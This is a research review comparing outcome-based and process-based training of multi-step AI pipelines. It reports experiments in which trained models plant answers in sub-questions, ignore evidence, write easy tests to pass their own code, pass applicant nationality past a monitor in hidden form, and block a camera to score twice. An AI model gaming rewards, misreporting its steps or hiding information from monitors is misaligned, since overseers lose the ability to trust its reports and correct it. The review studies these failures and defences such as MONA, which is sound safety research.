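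### Where the positions part

Much of this disagreement concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, but four of the questions behind it are open to evidence now:

1. **Drift.** Does training a pipeline on its final results move the subtask outputs away from their stated roles? Ought expects that it will, while those who would leave reasoning ungraded expect it to stay fairly readable if nobody rewards appearances.
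2. **Prevention.** If outputs do drift, is it enough to keep the final reward from reaching earlier steps? Karnofsky's version depends on this, and Byrnes and Ngo doubt that it controls what a capable model is aiming at.
3. **Cost.** How much performance do developers lose by judging steps, and on which tasks? Byrnes expects the loss to become enormous as AI advances, whereas Ought hoped that step-level training would do better wherever outcomes are slow or hard to measure.
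4. **Commercial viability.** Will companies that compete on results use process-based training at all, or has the success of outcome-based reinforcement learning already decided the matter?

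## Whether subtask outputs drift under outcome-based training

The scrambled version of MuZero showed that drift is possible in principle. In a pipeline it can take three forms.

In absorption, one step does another step's job. For example, a call that should only write search queries might work out the answer and put it in the query. In compensation, a step distorts its report to offset a later step's error. The remaining form is hidden information, where a message carries something a human reader cannot see, such as a private meaning for an ordinary word.

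The forms of drift damage the record in different ways. Absorption may leave every message readable, but it makes the step names misleading. Compensation puts false statements into the record, and hidden information leaves it incomplete.

### An extractor that learns to misreport

Suppose a pipeline advises whether to take a supplement. An extractor reads the studies and reports a large benefit, a small benefit or none. A faulty synthesiser then turns the report into advice, answering "take it" whenever the extractor reports any benefit. In 30% of cases the true benefit is small, and in 60% of those the right advice is not to take it, perhaps because of side effects. In the other 70% of cases, the pipeline is right 90% of the time.

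If the extractor reports small benefits accurately, the synthesiser is right in 40% of those cases, and the pipeline's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If the extractor reports small benefits as "none", the synthesiser answers "no" and is right in 60% of those cases, so overall accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%. Correcting the synthesiser instead would raise accuracy by the same amount.

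| Change | Final accuracy | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% |
| Extractor reports small benefits as "none" | 81% | 70% |
| Synthesiser answers "no" when the benefit is small | 81% | 100% |
| Both | 81% | 70% |

If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, a truthful report of a small benefit leads to an average reward of 0.4, and a false report of "none" leads to 0.6. The average also rises by 0.2 if the synthesiser changes its answer to "no" instead. Which of these changes training produces depends on which step tries the alternative more often and how quickly its weights change.

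Correcting either fault also removes the training signal that would correct the other. Once the extractor reports "none", the synthesiser no longer receives reports of small benefits, so training never corrects its fault. If training corrects the synthesiser first, "small" and "none" both lead to "no" and earn the same reward, so the extractor's output can drift between them.

The damage may appear only when someone changes the system. Suppose a developer installs a better synthesiser that uses each person's circumstances and, given an honest report, is right in 80% of the small-benefit cases. With an honest extractor, the system's accuracy rises to 87%. With the drifted extractor, it stays at 81% because the report no longer contains the information the synthesiser needs.

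A judge who compared each report with the studies would mark the false "none" as wrong, regardless of the advice that followed. The final reward does not include this comparison. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the training of research agents.

### Measuring whether modules do their jobs

The most careful measurements come from neural module networks, an older kind of decomposed system. Such a network turns a sentence about a picture into a short program and runs each instruction with a separate small neural network, called a module. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs and counts them, filters for the black ones and counts those, then checks whether the counts are equal. The modules that find and filter pass on a probability for each region of the picture.

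Researchers had mostly judged these modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, instead measured module-wise faithfulness, or how closely each module's output matches what it is supposed to compute. They used NLVR2, a test in which a system sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. They supplied the correct programs, so any unfaithfulness had to come from the modules.

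Experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a module's selections that were correct with the share of the annotated objects that it found. A perfect score is 1, but the regions available to the network limited its score to at most 0.89.

| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | Faithfulness (F1) |
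|---|---|---|
| One model without modules | 71.7% | Not applicable |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter and decontextualised inputs | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter and module pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, decontextualised inputs and module pretraining | 68.7% | 0.47 |

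The flexible counter had access to the picture's visual features as well as the probabilities it received, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the finding module gave meaningless probabilities to most regions, yet the counter returned the correct answer, three. Someone who checked only the answer would have missed this absorption. The restricted counter received no visual features, so it had to rely on the modules before it.

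Decontextualised inputs address a different shortcut. The network normally represents each word using the whole sentence, so the representation of "dogs" may also encode that the dogs should be black. The finding module can then select only black dogs, which leaves the filter nothing to remove. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use. Before this change, a module meant to find llamas had selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating.

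Pretraining the finding and filtering modules on their own tasks, using labelled pictures from another dataset, raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 with no change in accuracy. The benefit lasted through later training on final answers. Most of the 2.5-point gap in accuracy between the least and most faithful networks came from dropping the flexible counter. But even the best faithfulness score, 0.47, was about half the maximum possible with the available regions.

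The researchers ran a similar test on DROP, a dataset whose questions about written passages require counting, sorting or arithmetic. For 215 questions, annotators marked the words each module should have picked out. The error was larger when a module gave those words less probability. It was 11.2 with training on final answers and programs. Adding supervision of module outputs reduced it to 6.5, while the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

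An automatic procedure produced the added labels, which covered only the modules that find numbers and dates. Other modules also improved. The error of the general finding module fell from 13.7 to 7.6, so supervising a few steps may help the other steps keep performing their intended subtasks.

When Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the overall error went back up to 8.4. A question about the longest touchdown then had no step for choosing the longest, so the finding module had to choose it instead of returning every touchdown. A missing subtask can therefore cause absorption even when the remaining steps don't seem badly trained.

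"Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks" also tested whether faithful networks cope better with unfamiliar problems. On NLVR2, the test programs were longer than those in training, used more filters, or combined modules in new ways, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On DROP, the training questions covered maximums and "greater than", while the test questions covered minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules there raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithfulness may help most when a new problem needs the same intermediate results in a different combination, but these experiments are too few to establish that.

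Modules in other networks have drifted less from their intended functions. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, describes a network for marking objects in pictures. Its modules mostly worked as intended, but one ended up preparing the input for the others instead of performing its own task. The review also notes that the remedies have drawbacks, since restricted modules can learn less and supervised ones need more annotation.

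Later work still rarely measured the quality of subtask outputs. In *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023) often gave modules the correct output of the previous step during training and scored each module's output. They measured the accuracy of final answers but judged intermediate outputs by looking at visualizations.

The modules in these networks had to learn their roles during training, whereas a language model in a modern pipeline can usually follow an instruction such as "extract the results" from the start. Subramanian and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that training on a final score does not make each step learn its role, but weaker evidence that it makes steps drift from roles they already perform.

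### Language drift

Research on language drift examines what happens to initially meaningful messages during further training. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes an experiment in which one network translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. After both networks had learned to translate, the researchers trained them together on photo captions, using reinforcement learning for the first. Its reward was the probability that the second network assigned to the correct German sentence, with no score for the English itself.

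The researchers could measure every step because the task was translation. They compared both the English and the German with human translations using BLEU, which scores overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100.

| Training on the captions | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks, final reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
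| Final reward plus a reward for fluent English | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
| Final reward plus rewards for fluency and for matching the photograph | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |

Training both networks on the final result improved the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. Adapting the second network alone (second row) produced about 6 of the 8 points, so letting the English drift added only about 2.

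The two networks also developed a private vocabulary. In one trained model, "punk" came to mean "child", although no training example linked the two words. The model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English reference contained "child". For a caption about a child sitting on a rock, the first network wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The second network still produced a correct German sentence from this, but the English would have misled a human reader.

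A reward for fluency helped, but a fluent message could still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for English that matched the photograph. This reward is a local check on meaning because it does not depend on the German. With both extra rewards, the English recovered almost completely and the German was better than with the final reward alone. The researchers suggest that the constraints gave the networks a smaller and more stable set of possible languages to search. The ranges in the table come from training the fluency model on different collections of text.

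Two other groups found ways to limit drift without scoring each message against a reference. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task and had the original imitate samples from it. They report less drift and better task performance. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, reranked samples from a language model. They found that agents using this method communicated better with people in a game about pictures than agents using other methods.

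The translation networks were tiny by current standards, and their English was poor to begin with. Modern developers also often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as Nakano and colleagues did with WebGPT. Large language models are therefore less likely to end up repeating words. Milder changes still occur, such as the mixture of English and Chinese that DeepSeek found in R1-Zero's reasoning.

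### Information that a reader cannot see

Research on concept bottleneck models has found that an output can carry hidden information without strange language, even when its label is accurate. These models first predict concepts that people understand, then use only those predictions to reach a final answer. For example, a medical model might estimate whether a patient's tremors have increased and use that estimate to diagnose Parkinson's disease. If the estimate carries additional information that helps with the diagnosis, researchers call this concept leakage.

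In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a small test with three independent numbers, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The model had to decide whether at least two were positive. Its bottleneck could represent only two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive".

A bottleneck that passes on only two concepts, whether x is positive and whether y is positive, should make some mistakes. If x and y are both positive or both negative, the answer is certain. In the other half of cases, only one is positive, so the answer depends on z and the model has to guess. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. A network using the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, exactly the score expected from guessing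 in the uncertain cases.

When Mahinpei and colleagues trained both parts of the model together, it reached 0.999. The information about z had to be passing through the two numbers labelled x and y, and each predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. The concept part was still learning to predict its labels, so joint training had added information about z to these numbers without replacing the information about x and y.

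Training the concept part separately did not fully prevent this. In another experiment, the final task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept labels were useless for the task. They trained the concept network first, fixed its weights, and then trained a second network to do the task using the first network's probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

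The concept network had received no reward for helping to tell odd digits from even ones. But how much a digit resembles a 4 depends on its shape, and the second network learned to use that information. This is a problem for Ought's approach, because a local score can remove the incentive to hide information without removing the information. Training a later step on final results then rewards that step for using it.

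The amount of leakage depends partly on how much information a message can hold. A probability with many decimal places can hold much more than a yes or no, although Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of yes-or-no concepts can reveal more than expected. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that is in the probabilities but not in the yes-or-no labels. In the iron review, a summary of several hundred words can carry far more hidden information than a screening call that returns only three yes-or-no answers.

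Researchers have since become better at detecting and preventing leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so the labels no longer contain any information about the pictures. A model that still does well must be getting its information some other way. In the paper's tests, its new design shows no sign of leakage, while an older design leaks strongly through its continuous concept values.

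*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage, pointing out that a model restricted to its stated concepts can do much worse at the final task. In the x, y and z example, a bottleneck without z or leakage has to guess in half the cases. A designer could add the missing concept, but in practice may not know what it is.

### Pipelines of language models

Few researchers have trained a pipeline of language models on its final results and then measured what happened to the intermediate outputs. The existing tests from 2025 and 2026 find drift, mostly absorption, but they use short pipelines and mostly small models.

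One of them concerns a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent sets goals and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. Both use the same weights with different instructions, and every turn receives the same final reward. Li and colleagues also thought this arrangement could encourage free-riding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that the trained reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated the planner's work, so the planner did nearly everything.

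The researchers measured each message's influence by blocking the model's access to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents' messages had a substantial effect before training, but afterward the reasoning agent's influence had fallen well below the planner's. Accuracy on the MATH500 test did not improve, going from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems.

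Part of this drift came from the training algorithm rather than the final reward. The algorithm divided each conversation's update by the number of turns, so a turn in a successful two-turn conversation counted three times as much as one in an equally successful six-turn conversation. Blank and repetitive replies tended to produce shorter conversations. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With that correction and further rewards for influential steps and useful restarts, accuracy reached 78.4%.

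In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of workflow on mathematics and programming problems, using models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Every role received the final reward, but the researchers also graded each role's own answer. The roles that wrote candidate solutions got better at it, because a correct candidate usually helps the final answer. Training on results can therefore improve a step at its own task when doing that task well also improves the final result.

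The decision-making roles changed in a less expected way. In one workflow, a generator wrote an answer and an evaluator either accepted it or sent it back. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version with separate weights for each role, training raised accuracy on mathematics from 28.7% to 57.6%. Yet the trained evaluator rejected only 2 of the 99 wrong answers that the generator had finished, compared with 683 of the 756 wrong answers that had run into the length limit.

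Meanwhile, the generator had learned to finish its first attempt mainly when that attempt was likely to be right. An unfinished answer therefore became a signal to try again, and the evaluator's verdict came to depend more on whether the answer was finished than on the mathematics. A fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator at this size. A verdict of "correct" in the record therefore does not show that the evaluator found no mistake.

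The pattern did not hold in every setting. In one setting with shared weights, the evaluator rejected 115 of 200 finished wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues also trained each version only once, and these counts describe the evaluator after training, so they don't show how much training changed it.

In a smaller example, the drift served no purpose. In a programming workflow with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the workers stopped adding the marks that close a block of code. The grader would have failed answers without these marks, but a later step added them, so the omission never reduced the final reward.

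### Planted answers and ignored evidence

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) provides the most direct test. One of its two pipelines answers questions that require several facts. A decomposer with 7 billion parameters reads the question and some passages, then splits the question into simpler ones. A solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers these in order. The decomposer is instructed to refer to earlier answers by number instead of writing those answers into its questions.

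Accuracy rose from about 24% to 55% during training that rewarded only correct final answers. Over the same period, the share of sub-questions with an answer planted in them rose from 14% to 60%. Most of that increase came in a single pass through the training data, when the share tripled.

One question was which other county borders the county that contains Imperial, Texas. The decomposer should have produced one subquestion about where Imperial is and another about which counties border "#1", the answer to the first. Instead, it took the name Pecos County from the passages and produced a question about that county's neighbours, so the solver no longer had to work out where Imperial is. The division of work had broken down, but the messages were still in plain English, so a careful reader could spot the problem in this example.

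Drift was harder to detect in their other pipeline, which wrote a search query, retrieved a Wikipedia passage with a fixed search tool, and had a reader model answer yes or no from the passage. The researchers tested the reader by altering the evidence. For the question "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?", they replaced the true passage with one placing Mount Diablo in Nevada. A reader that followed the evidence should have changed its answer from yes to no.

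Before reinforcement learning, the reader gave the answer that the altered evidence supported 86% of the time. Afterwards it did so 54% of the time, close to the 50.6% expected from a reader that ignored the passages. It had learned to rely on what it remembered from its original training, partly because the earlier search step sometimes returned the wrong passage and memory was often safer.

Reading the messages could not have revealed this, because the passage said that both mountains were in California and the answer was "yes", so the answer appeared to be based on the passage. The researchers found the drift only when they changed the passage and the answer stayed the same. The drift also happened without any reward for how the messages looked, which is evidence against the hope that messages will keep their roles as long as only correctness is rewarded.

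Cao and colleagues tried to prevent the drift with a penalty they call Role Anchor. For each possible next token v, a word or part of one, they calculate how much the role instructions change its probability:

u(v) = log p(v | role instructions) − log p(v | neutral instructions)

The method subtracts the average of u over the five most likely tokens, which leaves only the instructions' relative effect on each token. It then penalises the squared difference between this result and that of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The model's answers can change, but its instructions should keep influencing them in the same direction as before.

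| Pipeline and measure | Final reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer: final accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions with a planted answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Reader: final accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader: follows altered evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: still answers correctly from an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |

These figures are averages over three runs near the end of training. In the decomposer pipeline, an average of 86% of the improvement disappeared under the penalty, and Cao and colleagues conclude that most of it had come from the decomposer doing the solver's job. The planted answers support that conclusion, but the exact share is uncertain because the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning and the figure varied considerably between runs.

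The researchers chose a weak solver to increase the pressure on the decomposer. A stronger solver would gain less from planted answers, so the 86% does not measure how much of the improvement in an ordinary pipeline comes from drift. The setup is still realistic, because developers often use a capable model to plan and a cheaper one to carry out the plan.

The reader pipeline lost much less accuracy. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the weakest penalty made the reader more faithful to the evidence and raised accuracy from 34% to 41%. The accuracy gain could be noise, because the test had only 176 questions and the version without a penalty scored nearly 45% in the main comparison.

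Role Anchor does not need a judge for every kind of step, so it needs fewer resources than the local scoring Ought proposed. However, it can only preserve the effect that role instructions had on the original model, which may be small. Before training, the decomposer's instructions reduced planted answers from 21% of sub-questions to 13%. Every step also still receives the final reward, so the outcome depends on the balance between that reward and Role Anchor's penalty. MONA's loan-application experiment tests withholding the final reward from earlier steps instead.

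## Experiments that change only whether the final reward reaches earlier steps

Farquhar and colleagues trained models on the same tasks with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) and with ordinary reinforcement learning, and scored every step the same way in both. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave each step credit for the scores of later steps.

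### What each method maximises

Suppose an agent takes a series of actions, and action i earns an immediate reward, rᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises the present reward plus all the later ones:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's foresight approval, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

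The optimisation is myopic, meaning that it stops at the present step, but it uses non-myopic approval from an overseer who considers what the action is likely to lead to. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance. The researchers let the model complete whole runs, cut each run into single-step episodes, and trained on those episodes with an ordinary algorithm.

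In a pipeline, this amounts to using the process-based update rule for every step except the last. The last step writes the answer and receives the final score as its immediate reward, so MONA still trains that step on the result.

Shah has stressed that scoring each step and cutting off later rewards are separate choices. In the experiments with language models, both methods scored each step, but the ordinary method also let later scores reach earlier steps. The experiments therefore test whether step-level supervision is enough when the final reward still reaches those steps.

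### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's effect as a theorem about causal diagrams. An agent has a control incentive over something if the agent's action can affect it and it can affect a reward that training counts. Under ordinary training, an action can affect every later state of the world and the reward at each one, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the agent has a control incentive only over the immediate result of its action and over the reward and approval for that action.

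The theorem describes what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out Byrnes's worry that a model may acquire long-term aims that nobody rewards. The paper also proves a version of Ngo's equivalence, in which MONA with a perfectly far-sighted approver produces an agent that is optimal for the original reward, including its loopholes. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer either failing to foresee a loophole or objecting to it.

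### Writing tests, then code

In the first experiment, a model received a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a program, which the trainer scored by running it against those tests. This setup represents work that people can't easily check, where they rely on the AI to help specify what counts as success.

Another language model rated each test from 0 to 1 for whether it used a valid input and gave the correct answer. The rating did not measure whether the ten tests together covered the problem. One problem in the dataset is to determine whether a triangle with given side lengths is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would be valid and correct, but a program that always answers "true" would pass them all.

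The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Suppose the model writes ten perfectly rated tests in two different runs. In one run they are thorough, and the program passes 6 of them. In the other they are easy, and the program passes all 10. Ignoring some small adjustments, the two methods would credit the test-writing step as follows:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
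|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA is indifferent between the two sets.

The ordinarily trained model learned to write easy tests and programs that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on proper tests that were not used in training. Both models tried the easy-test strategy during training, so MONA's success was not merely due to its model never finding that strategy.

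As in the drift described earlier, the test-writing step had moved from specifying the problem to making the next step's work easy. Each test was still correct on its own, so only someone who asked what the tests left out would have noticed the change.

### Loan decisions based on a summary

The second experiment is closer to a text pipeline. A model read an invented loan application and summarised the factors relevant to the decision. The same model, shown only this summary, then accepted or rejected the application. The decision was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. Another model monitored the first step by reading the whole summary and lowering that step's score if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

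The researchers built the data so that nationality would predict the label better than cash flow. They marked each application "accept" or "reject" according to whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. They then reversed a random 30% of these labels and assigned nationalities to match the final labels. As a result, cash flow predicted 70% of the final labels and nationality predicted all of them.

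A decision that matched the label earned 1, and any other decision earned −1. A model that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Any higher average meant the decision step was somehow learning the applicant's nationality from the summary.

To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct label the same. The change should not affect a model that ignores nationality, but a model that relies on it will start making wrong decisions.

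| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for decisions | Close to 1 | About 0.4 |
| Average penalty from the monitor, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing the nationality | Large fall in reward | Almost none |

All five training runs of each method showed the same pattern. The ordinarily trained model had learned to get nationality past a monitor that almost never objected. This is the form of drift that the previous section called hidden information, and here it arose between two language model calls that exchanged ordinary English. A person reading the summaries would have seen a plausible list of financial considerations.

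The monitor's penalty was not the cause. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, yet it still left nationality out of the summary and passed it on in hidden form. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a lending decision. Reinforcement learning then improved on what the model was already inclined to write, which made it easier to find a way to hide nationality in the summary than to start stating it openly.

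The reversed penalty gave the model a reason to be open, but it made no visible difference. This counts against the view that messages stay readable as long as nobody penalises their content. The final reward pushed the model to pass on nationality, and the model's existing habits determined how it did so. Simply removing the monitor would therefore probably have produced the same result.

The monitor hardly ever objected in this task, so MONA's summarising step received nearly the same score every time, and a model learns almost nothing from a constant score. Most of what the MONA model learned must have come from the decision step. The experiment shows that cutting off the final reward can stop a summariser from going wrong, but not that approval can train a summariser to write better summaries.

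Two other problems could have distorted the result. Both steps used the same weights, so training the decision step could have changed the summaries indirectly. The summaries might also have contained accidental clues to nationality, as the digit probabilities of Mahinpei and colleagues did about odd and even numbers. MONA still rewarded the decision step for matching the label, so training would have encouraged it to use such clues. Because changing the nationality had almost no effect, neither problem can have been large here. Both could be larger with longer or more detailed summaries.

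### A camera and two boxes

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a less realistic setup to gain more control. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes, with a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera at the other end of the bottom row watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

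Blocking the camera takes several moves that earn no immediate reward, so an agent has an incentive to make them only if it gets credit for later rewards. The researchers varied how many future steps the training method took into account, from one (MONA) to the whole game. To provide the approval, they calculated in advance how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position, then added this value to the reward.

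With perfect approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera, while agents with long horizons learned to block it. The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. The myopic agent then often failed to complete the task, and needed a somewhat longer horizon to compensate for the errors. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without blocking the camera.

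Approval can also be too noisy to help. An agent trained without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent trained with very noisy approval.

In another version, the grid had four partly transparent boxes, and blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. When the hack required more boxes, the agent learned it only at longer horizons. A developer could in principle let each step receive credit from a few later steps, provided every serious hack takes longer than that. Since nobody knows in advance how long the shortest hack is, the researchers recommend a cautious estimate.

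A longer horizon does not always bring more reward or more danger. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the path that looks best over two steps turns out badly. For the same reason, a myopic agent might take the first step of a hack by accident if that step looks good by itself. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but it means they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks.

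MONA can remove a hack that the agent has already learned, so its effect can't come only from keeping the agent from discovering the hack. The researchers started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time and trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch.

### Why freezing the later steps is not enough

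In all these experiments, the approval came from a judge that did not see what happened next. In a pipeline, a developer could instead give each summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and use the score of the resulting decision as the summary's approval. This needs no expert to judge summaries. It also seems to follow the rule against passing rewards back, since each update covers one step and the later model can't learn to cooperate with the earlier one.

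When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, the summarising step learned to pass on nationality in a form that influenced the fixed decision model. Changing the nationality on the applications again changed the decisions. The decision model had never been trained to look for hidden information, but the summarising step learned to exploit how it responded to different summaries.

The fixed model's result is another step score computed from the final outcome, so training the summariser on it is still outcome-based, even if the trainer calls the score "approval".

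Freezing the later step can even make matters worse. In the supplement pipeline, training could raise the score either by correcting the faulty synthesiser or by teaching the extractor to misreport small benefits. Freezing the synthesiser leaves only the misreporting, so training will push the extractor towards it.

Letting both steps learn also creates the danger that they will develop hacks that depend on working together. When the researchers tested the ordinarily trained loan model with a fixed decision model, they found that its early strategy needed little cooperation between the steps, but the better strategy it found later in training did depend on it. Keeping the later step fixed limits a pipeline to simpler hacks like the early one, which were enough to defeat the monitor.

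This is the most important of these results for decomposed systems because the arrangement that failed is so convenient. A developer who trains a search step around an answering model rented from another company has to leave the later step frozen. Final answers from that model are also much cheaper to collect than expert judgements of search queries.

### Where approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues list possible approval schemes roughly from safest to least safe, and the frozen model is one of them. The table applies these schemes to a screening call in the iron review.

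| How the overseer sets the approval | Which verdicts can earn it |
|---|---|
| Imagines completing the review personally after this verdict | Those that fit a plan the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the verdict will be to the pipeline, without watching the later steps | Those whose usefulness the overseer can see |
| Asks a better forecaster to make that prediction | Those the forecaster expects to score well, even by a trick the overseer would miss |
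| Actually completes the review and scores the result | Those that nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| Simulates the rest of the pipeline and scores the result | Those that work in the simulation, including by tricks |
| Runs the real pipeline and uses its final score | The same ones as under ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second scheme to be right in many cases and used it in their main language model experiments. They place the failed loan experiment in the fourth row, with the frozen model standing in for the overseer.

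The third row shows how easily final results can start to influence the reward for earlier steps again. An overseer might use a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen, to forecast how well a loan summary will score. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would bet on a high score, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why they expected one. The researchers first listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but a few months later warned that a highly accurate forecast brings back the incentive for long hacks.

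The last two rows are distinct for a robot or a trading program, because a simulation always differs from the real world. They are almost the same for a text pipeline, because its later steps are model calls that the developer can run at any time. Text pipelines therefore lack a safeguard that robots and trading programs have, which is that a hack would earn nothing in the fifth row if it depended on a feature of the world that the simulation leaves out.

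If judges could see nothing that happens after a step, some steps would be very hard to judge, especially search queries, which are meant to find the right papers. Shah has suggested a modest exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer would see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens, but nothing after that. In the iron review, a judge could see the list of papers that a query returned, but not the summary. The query could then earn approval only by producing a good list, which the judge can read.

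### Replacing the ideal approver with a learned one

Camera Dropbox calculated approval from the intended behaviour, which no real overseer would have. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced this with a learned approver in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's moves, one to estimate the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

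| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with the best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they confirm what the original runs found but are not a replication. Only the figures in the last column come from new training.

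With the learned approver, Heath's agent showed no hacking, but it usually failed to get any box into the hole. These results can't be attributed to the approver alone, because the agent also had much less training. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, less than a three-hundredth of the original million, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can't push in one box is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacking may reflect this failure and not any protection from MONA. With a full million steps, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to exploit the classifiers.

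The approver is a classifier, and training it to recognise the hack requires labelled examples. These are easy to produce in a small grid, where a program can count the boxes in the hole. But MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack, so training the approver on labelled hacks tests only the easier case. Heath's experiment leaves open whether an imperfect judge can give enough guidance without such labels.

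### Short tasks, an old model and hacks within one step

Both experiments with language models had only two steps, whereas the iron review has at least five and can loop back to an earlier one. With two steps, the approver has to look only one step ahead. In a long pipeline, the approver of the first step would have to foresee how useful it will be several steps later, unless the subtask makes sense by its own standards, as Ought recommends. Camera Dropbox has longer runs, but its main results depend on approval derived from a known solution.

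The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. In the programming task, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it was already good at such problems and training had little left to improve. Without the instruction, ordinary training still led to easy tests and MONA still avoided them, but the MONA model learned nothing new. The researchers believe the instruction affected learning in subtle ways. In some early versions of the task, the model tried to cheat so rarely that both methods were safe, so the contrast between them depends on the model being inclined to try hacks.

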